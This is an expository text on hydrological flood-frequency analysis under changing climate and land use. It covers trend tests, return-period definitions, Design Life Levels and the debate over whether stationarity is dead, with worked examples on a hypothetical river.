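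Even modest short-term persistence increases false alarms. If neighbouring years on the invented river have a correlation of 0.3, the true standard error of the slope is about 1.36 times the calculated one, and the false-alarm rate is about 15 percent. Using the larger standard error brings the false-alarm rate back to 5 percent, but it also reduces the power to detect the rise of 1 m³/s a year, from 12 to 9 percent with fifty years of data and from 61 to 38 percent with a hundred. Cohn and Lins found that their adjusted test lost little power when there was no persistence, but some loss is unavoidable when there is, because larger natural swings make a real trend harder to detect.

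Their most disputed example was the average temperature of the northern hemisphere from 1856 to 2002. Every model they fitted gave a warming of about 0.005°C a year. The p-value was about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ if years were assumed to be independent, but about 7 percent in models with both short-term and long-term persistence. They suggested that natural dynamics might explain the warming. A reply on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, objected that they were setting statistics against physics. The objection is strong because a statistical model can allow large natural swings without explaining where the heat would come from. Engineers seldom have physical evidence about a single river as strong as that for global warming, so the choice of persistence model matters more for river records.

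### Pooling rivers

Hydrologists can gain statistical power by analysing many gauges together. Armstrong, Collins and Snyder (2010), in *Evidence for increased flood risk in New England over the past century*, used the Mann–Kendall test to look for trends in 23 rivers. Eighteen had upward trends, but only six of these were significant, even at the 10 percent level. Taken one at a time, the rivers are weak evidence, but if they were independent and each equally likely to trend up or down, 18 or more of the 23 would trend upward only about 0.5 percent of the time.

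The rivers are not independent, however, because one storm or one wet decade can raise floods across a region. Suppose an analyst averages the yearly peaks of ten rivers like the invented one, all rising by 1 m³/s a year. With independent rivers, fifty years of data would give a power of 71 percent instead of 12. If the average correlation between rivers is ρ, then m rivers carry only as much information as

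m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, ten rivers are worth 2.7 and the power is 26 percent. Extra gauges add little after that, since no number of them is worth more than 1/ρ, or 3.3 independent rivers, which caps the power at about 31 percent.

An analyst who ignored the correlation between the ten rivers would also find a false trend almost a third of the time. Vogel and colleagues credit Douglas and co-workers with showing in 2000 that many reported US flood trends lost their significance after a proper correction for this correlation. Pooling also assumes that the rivers share a trend. In a region where cities increase some floods and dams reduce others, the average may show no change.

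### Why a test should not choose the model

Fitting a non-stationary model only when a trend test is significant works badly on the invented river. About seven times in eight, the engineer finds nothing significant and sets the trend to zero. Otherwise the engineer adopts a slope of at least 2.46 m³/s per year in size, because no smaller estimate is significant, and sometimes the slope is in the wrong direction. The true slope is 1, so the procedure never gives an answer close to it. Confidence intervals computed afterwards are also usually too narrow, because they are calculated as if the engineer had known which model to use from the start.

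A non-significant result is also very weak evidence against the trend. An engineer who initially gave even odds to no trend and a rise of 1 m³/s a year should lower the probability of the rise only from 50 to 48 percent. A significant result would raise it to about 71 percent if the years are independent. If they are not, persistence could have produced the result.

In *Untenable nonstationarity*, Serinaldi, Kilsby and Lombardo (2018) criticize the habit of inferring non-stationarity from trend tests on short records. Slater and colleagues consider non-stationary methods useful mainly where engineers have good reason to suspect a physically plausible and predictable cause of change. By that standard, knowledge of the basin matters more than the p-value. An engineer can still report the fitted slope with its full interval and check how the design performs across that range. On the invented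 river, the interval would typically run from about −1.5 to 3.5 m³/s per year. This check doesn't show whether fitted trends predict later floods any better than a stationary model does.

### The costs of a missed trend and a false alarm

Testing for a trend at the 5 percent significance level limits the chance of a false alarm but not the chance of missing a real trend. Vogel, Rosner and Kirshen (2013), in *Likelihood of societal preparedness for global change*, objected that thousands of published studies had tested the hypothesis of no trend with little or no attention to power. They argued that missing a real trend can be the more damaging error, because it leaves society unprepared for the floods that follow.

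Suppose that on the invented river a trend of 1 m³/s a year and no trend are equally likely, and that preparing for the trend prevents the loss it would cause. With fifty years of data, the test detects the trend 12 percent of the time. The engineer would then do better on average to always prepare than to rely on the test, once a missed trend costs about a tenth more than a false alarm. For a levee protecting a city, a missed trend could easily cost many times more.

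But the even odds are an assumption, and preparing for a change that never comes also costs money. USGS's *Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis Using Regression in the North-Central United States* warns that overestimating floods can lead to excessive costs and underestimating them can endanger the public. A false trend can cause either error, since about half of the false trends found on stationary rivers are downward. If the invented river had no trend but its fifty-year record showed a barely significant decline, the fitted line would put the 100-year flood at the end of the record at about 700 m³/s. The true return period of that flow is about 55 years, so an engineer who trusted the trend would build the culvert too small.

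## Return periods when the hazard drifts

An engineer who decides that a river's floods are growing still has to state how safe a structure will be, but the usual measure, the return period, now changes over time. On the hypothetical river, the rise of 1 m³/s a year shortens the return period of a 760 m³/s flood from 100 years to 61 over half a century, so no single value describes the culvert's safety over its whole life.

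The spread can be much wider. Rootzén and Katz fitted a GEV model with a linear trend to the lowest temperature of each winter at Fort Collins. They estimated that the chance of a whole winter above 24°F was negligible in 2021 but would reach 2.1 percent in 2100, which corresponds to a return period of about 48 years.

Under stationarity, a "100-year flood" is both the flood with an average wait of 100 years and the flood that happens once a century on average. When the hazard drifts, these two meanings give different flows, and researchers have proposed each as the new definition.

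### The expected waiting time

The first proposal keeps the average wait. Wigley suggested it in 1988, and Olsen, Lambert and Haimes developed it ten years later. Salas and Obeysekera (2014), in *Revisiting the Concepts of Return Period and Risk*, applied it to the design of hydraulic structures. If p₁ is the chance of an exceedance in the first year, p₂ in the second and so on, the chance that the first n years all pass without one is the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Adding up these products gives the expected wait, a formula that also appears in the lecture notes TU Delft's *Return Period Under the Nonstationary Assumption*:

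T = 1 + (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) + …

If every year has the same p, the sum is 1/p, the ordinary return period.

The sum for the expected wait runs over all future years, including those after the structure is gone. On the invented river, the expected wait for a flood above 760 m³/s is about 60 years if the rise continues indefinitely and about 70 if it stops after fifty years. The culvert's fifty-year risk is about 48 percent in both cases, because it depends only on the years before the culvert is removed. An engineer who wanted an expected wait of 100 years would still build for 843 m³/s if the rise continues and 800 m³/s if it stops.

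If the location parameter fell by 1 m³/s a year forever, the river would have a 37 percent chance of never exceeding 760 m³/s again, so the expected wait for such a flood would be infinite. Yet the culvert would still have about a one-in-three chance of one within fifty years. No river's floods shrink forever, but the calculation depends on some assumption about the distant future, and an engineer has little basis for choosing one.

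Drift also makes the average wait a poorer summary of the possible waits. Under stationarity, the average determines their whole distribution. Read and Vogel (2015), in *Reliability, return periods, and risk under nonstationarity*, showed that the distribution under drift is more complex than the usual exponential. On the stationary river, a 100-year flood has a 13 percent chance of taking more than 200 years to arrive, but that chance drops to about 0.2 percent if the location rises by 1 m³/s a year. Read and Vogel (2016), in *Hazard function analysis for flood planning under nonstationarity*, proposed borrowing tools from medicine and manufacturing, where analysts routinely study how long patients survive and machines last when their risk changes with age.

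### One expected exceedance

The second proposal keeps the average count. Laurent and Parey used it in 2007 for extreme temperatures in France, defining the 100-year level as the one that the temperature should reach or exceed on one day, on average, over the next hundred years. For yearly maxima, the analyst looks for the level at which the yearly chances add up to one:

p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀₀ = 1.

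For the invented river, this gives about 815 m³/s. The sum covers only a hundred years, so the analyst does not have to guess what happens after that.

But fixing the expected count also fixes the risk, as Rootzén and Katz pointed out. When the yearly chances are small and the years are independent, the chance of no exceedance is close to exp[−(p₁ + p₂ + …)]. If the sum is one, the chance of at least one exceedance is about 1 − e⁻¹, or 63 percent, regardless of the trend or the length of the period. Shortening the period to the culvert's fifty years lowers the level to about 717 m³/s, which is below the stationary 100-year flood, and the chance of exceeding it during the culvert's life is again 63 percent. That risk may be tolerable for a footpath, but it would be unacceptable for a dike protecting a city.

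### Design Life Level

Rootzén and Katz proposed starting from the risk itself. The designer states the years of service and an acceptable chance p of at least one exceedance during them. The Design Life Level is the water level, flow or rainfall that has exactly that chance. To find it, an analyst:

1. fits a model that gives a distribution F_t for the maximum in each year t;
2. multiplies the distributions for all the years of service, assuming the years are independent, to get the distribution of the largest value in the whole period;
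3. finds the level x at which the product F₁(x)F₂(x)…F_N(x) equals 1 − p.

If the distribution is the same every year, this reduces to the design-life calculation for a stationary river. It also applies when the years are dependent, although the simple product does not.

In their example, the yearly highest water level at a hypothetical dike follows a GEV distribution with a shape of 0.1. Its location and scale both start at 1 metre in 2015 and rise by 0.002 metres a year. Because both grow at the same rate, the level with any given yearly chance of being exceeded grows at that rate too, by about 10 percent over fifty years. For service from 2015 to 2064 and a risk of 5 percent over the whole period, the Design Life Level is 11.5 metres. An engineer who assumed that the 2015 distribution would last would build to 10.9 metres, the level with a return period of 975 years, and the risk under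 the trend would be about 6.5 percent. A dike in service from 2065 to 2114 would need 12.6 metres to keep the risk at 5 percent, so the required height depends on the dates of service as well as its length.

The expected wait for a flood above 11.5 metres is 251 years if the trend continues and 788 if it stops in 2064. The gap is far larger than on the invented river because the dike has a 95 percent chance of getting through its design life without a flood above that level, so the average depends mostly on later years. For a 1 percent risk, the Design Life Level is 15.2 metres and the two waits are 431 and 3,839 years. A stricter standard makes the expected wait depend more on the years after the design life, which have no bearing on the dike.

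A Design Life Level limits the total risk over a structure's life but not how that risk is spread across the years, so a dike could meet the 5 percent target with most of the risk in its last decade. Rootzén and Katz added a variant, the Minimax Design Life Level, which keeps the chance of an exceedance at or below a set limit in every year. The analyst finds the level that has that chance of being exceeded in each year and takes the highest. For a limit of 0.1 percent a year in 2015–2064, this gives 12.0 metres. A dike built to that level is safer than required in all but its worst year, and its fifty-year risk is about 4 percent.

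On the invented river, with the location rising by 1 m³/s a year, the rules compare as follows.

| Design rule | Flow (m³/s) | Chance of an exceedance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Today's 100-year flood | 760 | 48% |
| Expected wait of 100 years, rise stops after year 50 | 800 | 36% |
| Minimax level, at most 1% in any of the 50 years | 810 | 33% |
| One expected exceedance in 100 years | 815 | 32% |
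| Expected wait of 100 years, rise continues | 843 | 25% |
| Design Life Level, 5% in 50 years | 1,015 | 5% |

The first five rows are all versions of a 100-year standard, yet the chance of failure in the riskiest is almost double that in the safest. The Design Life Level is much higher mainly because its target is stricter. Under stationarity, the flow with a 5 percent chance of being exceeded over fifty years was already 988 m³/s, so the trend adds only 27 m³/s. The choice of acceptable risk matters more here than the trend, and Rootzén and Katz acknowledged that it may not be straightforward, since it requires weighing costs and benefits over the structure's life.

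Estimates under this definition can still be imprecise. Rootzén and Katz studied the wettest winter day at Manjimup in Western Australia, where the fitted location parameter falls by 0.17 mm a year. They estimated a 5 percent level of 121 mm for 2011–2060, with a standard error of 36 mm. A rough 95 percent interval therefore runs from 50 to 192 mm, and even that assumes the linear trend holds.

### Whether to drop the return period

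If the designer has to state a period and a probability anyway, the return period may be unnecessary. Read and Vogel recommended replacing it with reliability, the chance that a planning period passes without an exceedance. For the culvert, drift lowers the fifty-year reliability from 60.5 to about 52 percent. Their objections to the average return period apply to stationary rivers too. It leaves out the planning period, may be a poor guide to the time until the next flood, and is unfamiliar to planners in other areas of water management.

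In *Dismissing return periods!*, Serinaldi (2015) argued that people widely misuse return periods even in the simplest stationary case, and that extending them to changing hazards, or to floods described by several variables, introduces new errors. He preferred to use the yearly probability of exceedance and the risk of failure during the design life, which keep their meaning when the hazard changes.

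Volpi, Fiori and colleagues (2015), in *One hundred years of return period*, took a milder view. They attributed the popularity of the return period, which dates from 1914, to its ease of use, but warned that it rests on assumptions that users need to check. A designer who wants to keep using return periods can convert the lifetime risk back into one. A stationary river with a fifty-year risk of 48 percent at 760 m³/s would exceed that flow once every 77 years on average, so "77-year flood" is a fair label for the culvert's design flow over those fifty years. The label would be wrong for a bridge built to last a century on the same river. Serinaldi's case is therefore stronger for calculation than for communication, where return periods can still be used if the dates they cover are given.

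### A shortcut for slow drift

Another response is to keep T = 1/p wherever the hazard changes slowly enough. Calvani and Perona first presented this idea in a congress paper, *Weakly Non-Stationary Return Period Analysis of Rainfall Events* (2025), for rainfall events arriving as a Poisson process. Calvani and Perona (2026), in *Return period analysis of weakly non-stationary processes with trends*, extended it to the GEV distribution. They call a process weakly non-stationary if the return period T(t), computed from the probability in year t alone, changes no faster than a chosen rate a:

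|dT/dt| ≤ a.

Since T and t are both in years, a has no units. Setting a = 0.05 allows a 100-year flood to become at most a 95-year flood over the next century. Calvani and Perona used this condition to derive closed formulas for the fastest permitted trend in each parameter. For a 100-year level and a = 0.05, the frequency of events may rise by only about 0.05 percent a year. Within such limits, they found that 1/p differed from the full expected waiting time by about 5 percent.

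The invented river is well outside those limits. Its return period at 760 m³/s initially falls by almost exactly one year per year, so a is about 1. The shortcut gives a return period of 100 years, but the expected wait if the rise continues is 60 years, an error of 67 percent. For a to be 0.05, the location parameter could rise by only about 0.05 m³/s a year. The fifty-year risk would then be 39.9 percent, compared with 39.5 percent with no trend. For a design like this, the shortcut is accurate only when the trend is so small that the engineer could almost ignore it.

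Calvani and Perona justified the method largely by the computing time it saves. In one of their examples, with an initial return period of 200 years and a very slow trend, the first 500 terms of the waiting-time sum reached 73 percent of the true value and the first 1,000 reached 97 percent. An ordinary computer can compute a thousand such terms in well under a second, so the time saved is small. In February 2026, an anonymous referee made a similar objection in the public review of the preprint, *Return period analysis of weakly non-stationary processes with trends*, and called uncertainty in the estimated trend the main difficulty. The referee also found the choice of *a* arbitrary and asked whether it should depend on acceptable design risk.

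The published paper partly addresses the concern about uncertainty by showing how to give a forecast parameter a probability distribution and calculate the chance that it stays within the limit. In its example, for a 25-year level with a = 1, the average forecast crosses the limit after about 13 years. The formulas can help an engineer check how long a stationary calculation remains acceptable, which seems a better use than saving computer time. But the waiting time they approximate still depends on what happens after the structure is gone.

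### Designers, insurers and householders

The designer of a culvert or dike makes one decision that has to last for decades, so the Design Life Level suits the problem best, with the minimax level as a check on the final years. But a dam's operator can change its operating rules over time. For such cases, Rootzén and Katz suggested plotting the level that has a fixed probability of being exceeded each year, which shows how much the rules must change to keep the risk constant.

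An insurer who renews policies every year needs the current yearly probability and can raise the premium as that probability grows. On the invented river, the yearly chance of a claim on cover for floods above 760 m³/s would rise from 1 percent to 1.6 percent after fifty years. For a longer commitment, the expected count is useful, despite its faults as a design rule. If every such flood costs the same and owners repair the damage each time, the expected loss is the cost of one flood multiplied by the expected number of floods. Drift raises the expected number over fifty years from 0.50 to 0.65, so the expected loss rises by 30 percent. The lifetime risk would understate this increase because it counts two floods the same as one.

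Householders mostly want to know whether their house will flood while they live there. Suppose it floods whenever the river exceeds 760 m³/s. Under stationarity, the chance of at least one flood during a thirty-year mortgage is 26 percent. With the drift, it is about 30 percent for a family that buys now and 35 percent for one that buys in twenty years. A seller could truthfully tell the first family that the house floods in a "100-year flood", but that sounds remote. "A three in ten chance of flooding before the mortgage ends" gives them both the risk and the period it covers.

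## The claim that stationarity is immortal, and the reply

These design rules require the engineer to know how the hazard will change. Between 2011 and 2015, several hydrologists argued that engineers seldom know this and should keep their stationary models when they don't. Lins and Cohn (2011), in *Stationarity*, suggested that "humility may be more important than physics" when nobody understands a river's long-term behaviour. Matalas, in *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity*, called the death premature. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, went furthest, declaring stationarity immortal. Milly and his co-authors replied to all of them in 2015.

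### A property of models

Much of the dispute turned on a definition from the 1930s, by the mathematicians Khinchin and Kolmogorov. It applies to a stochastic process, a model that assigns a random variable to each moment in time. The process is stationary if

F(x_t₁, x_t₂, …, x_tₙ) = F(x_t₁₊τ, x_t₂₊τ, …, x_tₙ₊τ)

for every set of times and every shift τ, where F is the joint probability distribution of the values at those times. With a single time, this means that every year has the same distribution, which is how Milly and colleagues described stationarity in 2008 (they also allowed for a yearly cycle). The strict version adds that the relationships between years must stay the same. Floods in 2050 and 2051, for example, must be as closely related as floods in 1950 and 1951.

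A river has only one history, while the definition of stationarity concerns all the histories that a model could generate. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari concluded that only models, not real rivers, can be stationary or non-stationary. Koutsoyiannis (2012), in *A Comment on Stationarity and Nonstationarity*, reduced the 2008 slogan to "things change", which he said people had known since Heraclitus. Not all the critics limited these terms to models. Lins and Cohn called non-stationarity "a characteristic of the natural world" in an earlier version of their paper, which Olsen, Kiang and Waskom (2010) included in *Workshop on Nonstationarity, Hydrologic Frequency Analysis, and Water Management*.

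Under this definition, a stationary process can still change a great deal. Koutsoyiannis (2011), in *Hurst-Kolmogorov dynamics and uncertainty*, generated 1,000 values from a model whose average stays level for a while and then jumps. Each level came from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and lasted 50 steps on average. He added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. In the first hundred values the average jumps from 1.8 to 3.5, and an analyst could easily conclude that the distribution had shifted, even though the model's rules never changed.

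The example is unusually dramatic. A level of 3.5 is three standard deviations above the mean, and the model would produce one that high only about once in 740 draws. But smaller jumps would be common, and an analyst with a short record could misread those too.

### Change that nobody can predict

In a probability model, the mean and variance for a given year are fixed numbers, even if nobody knows their values. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari therefore argued that a non-stationary model needs a deterministic function of time, a formula that gives at least one of these statistics for every year. They wanted modellers to derive the function by reasoning about causes, then test it on data not used to build it. Without such a function, they thought modellers should treat the change as random and use a stationary model with a wider spread.

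Montanari and Koutsoyiannis illustrated this with white noise, a series of independent random values. Suppose the values vary around their mean with standard deviation σ_X. Now let the mean itself be random, drawn afresh each year from a normal distribution with mean μ_Z and standard deviation σ_Z. The combined process has a constant mean, μ_Z, and a constant standard deviation,

√(σ_X² + σ_Z²).

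It is therefore stationary, with a larger variance. The same happens on the invented river, where yearly peaks have a standard deviation of 128 m³/s. If the location also varied at random from year to year with a standard deviation of 50 m³/s, the total standard deviation would be 138 m³/s and the 100-year flood would rise from 760 to about 772 m³/s.

Treating unpredictable change as predictable makes a model look more precise than it is. In Koutsoyiannis's series of jumps, the unexplained variance is 0.04 if the modeller knows every future level and 0.38 otherwise. *Risks from dismissing stationarity* (2014), a conference abstract, warns that deterministic projections can create "an illusion of decreased uncertainty" in the same way.

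However, the white-noise example does not support Montanari and Koutsoyiannis's broader claim that unpredictable change always calls for a stationary model. The example works because the mean is drawn afresh every year. Suppose instead that the invented river's location will either rise by 1 m³/s every year or fall by 1 m³/s every year, with equal odds. The expected peak stays constant, but the variance of the peak grows every year, reaching 128² + t² after t years. The direction of the change is unpredictable, yet the process is non-stationary under the strict definition. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari's own paper includes the missing condition that the randomly changing part must itself be stationary.

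### The random part that remains

Every non-stationary model leaves something unexplained, and modellers have to assume that whatever is left is stationary. In the covariate models described earlier, for example, the standardized peaks, z_t, follow the same Gumbel distribution every year if the model is right. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis based their claim that stationarity is immortal largely on the need for this assumption.

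Matalas similarly argued that when a series combines a trend, a seasonal cycle and random movement, the random part can be stationary whatever the trend does. He also doubted that any trend could continue far into the future without catastrophic consequences, and thought a river might settle into a new stationary state around a different average. He concluded that hydrologists could add trends to their existing tools without needing a research effort as focused as the Harvard Water Program.

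The mathematics is right, but it doesn't help an engineer much in choosing which flood to design for, because a model's random part can be stationary even when its trend is badly wrong.

### Bias and variance

Montanari and Koutsoyiannis's most practical argument was that engineers should choose between stationary and non-stationary models as they would between any others. A non-stationary model that describes a change correctly reduces bias, the average error of its estimates. But fitting its extra parameters to the same record increases variance, the scatter of the estimates from one sample to another. A larger variance can make a design more expensive.

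Suppose the invented river's location rises by 1 m³/s a year, and an engineer uses fifty years of data to estimate the average yearly peak over the next fifty. A stationary model uses the average of the record, which is too low by 50 m³/s, with a standard error of 18. Its typical total error is the square root of the squared bias plus the variance, or 53 m³/s. A fitted straight line has no bias, but its slope has a standard error of 1.26 m³/s a year, and extending the line by fifty years multiplies that error by fifty. Its total error is about 65 m³/s. The stationary model gives the better estimate even though its assumption is false. The line does better only if the true trend is steeper than about 1.26 m³/s a year.

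A climate projection avoids the scatter in the fitted slope, but Montanari and Koutsoyiannis warned that an unreliable projection can increase both bias and variance. If the engineer relied on a projected fall of 1 m³/s a year, the estimate would be 100 m³/s too low instead of 50. Errors that varied between climate models would add scatter. But a projection doesn't have to be very accurate to help. On this river, any projected rise between 0 and 2 m³/s a year would give a smaller bias than assuming no change.

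### Cities and dams

The critics all accepted some role for trends, and several made an explicit exception for changes with known causes. Lins and Cohn noted in their workshop paper that urban growth can double the 100-year flood, and said engineers should clearly take that into account. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari accepted non-stationary models for planned changes, such as new dams, and for measured past changes, such as the growing share of a basin covered by a city.

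Even then, they usually preferred to "stationarize" the past data by adjusting it to future conditions, and then fit a stationary model. In the earlier example of a dam that lowered the invented river's peaks by 100 m³/s, an engineer could subtract 100 m³/s from each of the 25 peaks before the dam and fit one distribution to all fifty. A real dam reduces some floods more than others, so the engineer would have to simulate the reservoir's effect on each one. The method uses the whole record and avoids extending a false trend into the future. It works less well for a city that will keep growing throughout the culvert's life, because no single set of future conditions applies.

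The difficulty is deciding whether warming also counts as a known cause with predictable effects.

### The 2015 reply

Milly and colleagues answered with a simple decomposition of a river's flow:

Z = a + bz.

Here z is a stationary random process representing natural variability, while a and b are deterministic functions of time that might depend on human influence. a shifts the flow up or down, and b scales its variation. If either changes, Z is non-stationary even though z is stationary. For the invented river with a rising location, a is the location in each year, b is the constant scale of 100 m³/s, and z follows a standard Gumbel distribution.

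Milly and colleagues readily agreed that models need a stationary random part. They said their 2008 paper had declared stationarity dead for Z, the flow that planners deal with, and not for z. They called the rest of the disagreement semantic. They also agreed that extra parameters increase the variance of estimates, but asked whether planners should ignore the uncertainty from climate change just because it is hard to quantify.

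They objected that the reliability of projections is a matter of degree, since no model is perfectly reliable, even for urban growth. They agreed that climate models disagree widely and share biases, but called an entirely deterministic approach based on them "far-fetched" and denied ever proposing one. Each projection, in their view, was a sample of a possible future, subject to error and dependent on an assumed path of emissions. They said planners could estimate the probabilities of those errors and paths, or could use extreme scenarios, without assigning them probabilities, to find where a water system would fail.

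This also answers part of the argument about deterministic functions. A modeller can split the effect of warming into a projected change and a random error around it, and so use a projection without treating it as certain. Milly and colleagues wanted estimates that combined historical records with climate theory, models and expert opinion. They did not expect the records alone to reveal the change, partly because persistence can hide a trend.

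Lins and Cohn had suggested that engineers might recognize the increased uncertainty caused by climate change, and Koutsoyiannis and Montanari had recommended stationary models with "larger uncertainty". Milly and colleagues' most effective argument was that their critics' advice implied non-stationarity, because if the future has a wider distribution than the past, the distribution has changed, and the process is non-stationary by the strict definition.

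This reply works well against Lins and Cohn, who attributed the extra uncertainty to a new cause. It is less convincing against Koutsoyiannis and Montanari, because a river with long-term persistence may always have varied more than its short record suggests. In an example from Koutsoyiannis's 2011 paper, a 100-year record with strong persistence, equivalent to d = 0.4 in Cohn and Lins's notation, contains only as much information about the mean as 2.5 independent years. The usual estimate of the standard deviation is then about 22 percent too low. Widening the distribution to correct for this does not imply that the river has changed.

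Milly and colleagues still had no replacement. They shared the concern that dropping accepted methods for untested ones could lead to gross overdesign or catastrophic failures. Five years earlier, the organizers of the workshop where Lins and Cohn presented their paper had also reported that no alternative was apparent.

### Where the choice affects a design

The table shows the flow with a 5 percent chance of being exceeded at least once in the next fifty years on the invented river, under different assumptions about its location.

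| Assumed change in location (m³/s a year) | Design flow (m³/s) |
|---|---|
| None | 988 |
| Rise of 1 | 1,015 |
| Fall of 1 | 964 |
| Rise or fall of 1, equal odds | 992 |
| Rise or fall of 3, equal odds | 1,023 |

If the location is equally likely to rise or fall by 1 m³/s a year, the engineer needs 992 m³/s, whether the engineer calls the model non-stationary or stationary with a wider spread. That is 4 m³/s more than with no change, compared with 27 more if the rise were certain. If the possible change is 3 m³/s a year in either direction, the uncertainty alone adds 35 m³/s, so an engineer who cannot predict the direction may still need a larger culvert.

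The most important disagreement for design is therefore how much weight to give climate projections. Koutsoyiannis gave them practically none for hydrology, while Milly and colleagues thought they were useful despite their errors. Koutsoyiannis's position is hard to defend for average runoff in regions where nearly all models agree. For floods on a single river, where the direction of change is often uncertain, the two sides could choose similar designs. Matalas had earlier proposed judging such cases by estimating the expected economic regret from assuming stationarity, which is roughly the extra cost of having relied on it. The added cost of building larger may be small for a culvert but very large for a dam.

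Koutsoyiannis's example of a real decision was the water supply of Athens. Runoff in the Boeoticos Kephisos, one of the city's source rivers, had declined for decades before a drought from 1988 to 1994 cut it to 44 percent of its earlier average. If the trend were extended, the river would run dry by 2050, which he called absurd. A stationary model that treated years as independent also performed badly, giving the driest ten-year period a return period of 100,000 years. Adding long-term persistence to the model reduced that to 270 years, and Athens based its planning on this version.

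The example is good evidence against extending a fitted trend, but Milly and colleagues had not recommended that. It is stronger evidence for accounting for persistence, because the estimates of 100,000 and 270 years both come from stationary models.

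## Whether non-stationary models predict better

Both sides in this dispute argued mainly from definitions and worked examples. Other hydrologists used records from real rivers. Some measured how much uncertainty earlier non-stationary analyses had left out, and others withheld part of each record to test which model predicted it best.

### Three published cases, with intervals added

In *Stationarity is undead*, Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) reanalysed three published examples: Little Sugar Creek at Charlotte, North Carolina; the Red River of the North in North Dakota and Minnesota; and Assunpink Creek at Trenton, New Jersey. In one earlier analysis of Little Sugar Creek, the flood distribution varied with time, rainfall and population density, and the estimated return period of a given flow changed substantially over the record. Serinaldi and Kilsby added confidence intervals to the point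 estimates and examined how much the results depended on the choice of model. They concluded that when analysts infer the form of the trend from the record alone, a non-stationary model may give no practical improvement in estimates of extreme floods. A badly chosen form can easily give physically inconsistent results.

The invented river shows how this happens. Suppose its location parameter averages 300 m³/s over a fifty-year record, and an engineer using maximum likelihood estimates that it rises by 2 m³/s a year. The standard error of the slope is about 0.98, somewhat smaller than with ordinary regression, so the trend is just significant. Extending the trend puts the 100-year flood at 860 m³/s in the middle of the next fifty years, compared with 760 under stationarity. But the 95 percent interval runs from 712 to 1,008 m³/s, which is about a third wider than the stationary interval and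 includes the stationary estimate.

Even that interval assumes a linear trend. The same peaks could reflect a single jump of 50 m³/s halfway through the record, in which case the 100-year flood is now 785 m³/s and will stay there. The two models' forecasts differ by 75 m³/s, but fifty years of data are too few to tell the models apart. If the trend is linear, the linear model's log-likelihood should be only about half a unit higher than the jump model's.

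Serinaldi and Kilsby recommended non-stationary models only where analysts can identify a well-defined mechanism, because the model's form has to hold for the whole design life. Otherwise they preferred stationary models whose uncertainty estimates allow for persistence. The first recommendation is well supported, but the wider intervals of non-stationary models do not by themselves justify the second. Stationary intervals are narrower partly because the model assumes there is no trend, and a non-significant test does not rule one out.

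### Why a better fit does not settle the matter

Analysts often choose between such models with the Akaike information criterion,

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of parameters and ln L is the maximized log-likelihood. The model with the lowest value wins, so an extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 1. On a river with no trend, a fitted slope passes that test about 16 percent of the time. The Bayesian information criterion, BIC, replaces 2k with k ln n. With fifty years of data it is stricter, and a false slope passes about 5 percent of the time.

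AIC estimates how well a model would predict a fresh set of peaks from the same years. An engineer needs predictions for later years, which lie much further from the middle of the record. On the invented river, a given error in the slope causes about 13 times as much squared error over the next fifty years as over the fifty years of the record. If the trend continues, the squared error from ignoring it grows by the same factor, so distance alone does not favour either model. But AIC does not test whether the trend will continue. A model with a linear trend and one with a jump at a known date have the same number of parameters and can have almost the same AIC, yet they lead to different culvert designs.

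### Predicting the second half of the record

A split-sample test comes closer to the engineer's problem. Luke, Vrugt and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies*, ran one on 1,250 US records of yearly peaks. They fitted the log-Pearson Type III distribution to the first half of each record, using Bayesian inference, which yields a range of plausible parameter values with probabilities attached. They then compared three predictions with the peaks in the second half:

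- The stationary model keeps one distribution throughout.
- The non-stationary model fits a trend in the parameters and extends it through the second half.
- The "updated stationary" model fits the same trend, takes the parameter values at the end of the first half and holds them fixed from then on.

The stationary predictions did best overall, and the extended trend was rarely best. But where physical changes in the watershed had affected the first half of the record, the updated stationary model did much better than the other two. Luke and colleagues recommended it for estimating current flood risk in such watersheds.

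The invented river helps explain this ranking. The table gives the typical total error, in m³/s, when an engineer uses fifty years of data to predict the average yearly peak over the next fifty. This error combines bias and sampling error, as in the previous section.

| What the location does | Stationary | Updated stationary | Extended trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 18 | 36 | 65 |
| Rises by 1 m³/s a year throughout | 53 | 44 | 65 |
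| Rises by 2 m³/s a year, then stops when the record ends | 52 | 36 | 83 |
| Rises by 3 m³/s a year throughout | 151 | 84 | 65 |

The updated model applies the fitted slope over only about 25 years, from the middle of the record to its end. The extended trend applies it over 50 years on average, which doubles the effect of any error in the slope. The third row resembles a basin where a city grew until it ran out of land. There the updated model has the right distribution apart from sampling error, while the stationary model averages in decades of floods from when the city was smaller, and the extended trend assumes growth that has already stopped will continue.

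Extending the trend outperforms the updated model only if the trend continues and is steep, which on this river means more than about 2.1 m³/s a year. The updated model estimates the hazard at the end of the record, so it is only a starting point for designing a culvert in a basin that will keep changing during the culvert's life.

### When the trend model won

An earlier conference poster by the same group, *Flood Risk Analysis Using Non-Stationary Models* (Luke, Sanders and colleagues, 2015), gives more detail about the exceptions. It used 1,548 records, again fitting the models to the first half and testing them on the second. Among records with a trend, the stationary model predicted better in about 70 percent of cases, but the poster reported that the trend model was always preferable for those longer than 55 years.

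Longer records should help, because they make the slope estimate more precise while the error from ignoring a real trend grows. If an engineer splits a 55-year record of the invented river in half, the extended trend line predicts better than the stationary model only when the trend exceeds about 3.1 m³/s a year. With a 100-year record, the threshold falls to the previous section's 1.26. But the claim of "always" rests on preliminary results, and the 2017 paper still found that extending the trend was rarely the best option. The 55-year figure is more useful as evidence that record length matters than as a rule for choosing models.

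How the analyst selects the changing rivers also matters. The 70 percent figure comes from records with a trend in the peaks themselves, and trends selected that way tend to be exaggerated. For the invented river, the smallest significant slope is 2.46 m³/s a year. If the true slope is 1 m³/s a year, extending even that smallest significant slope overestimates the next fifty years' average by about 73 m³/s, while the stationary model underestimates it by 50 m³/s.

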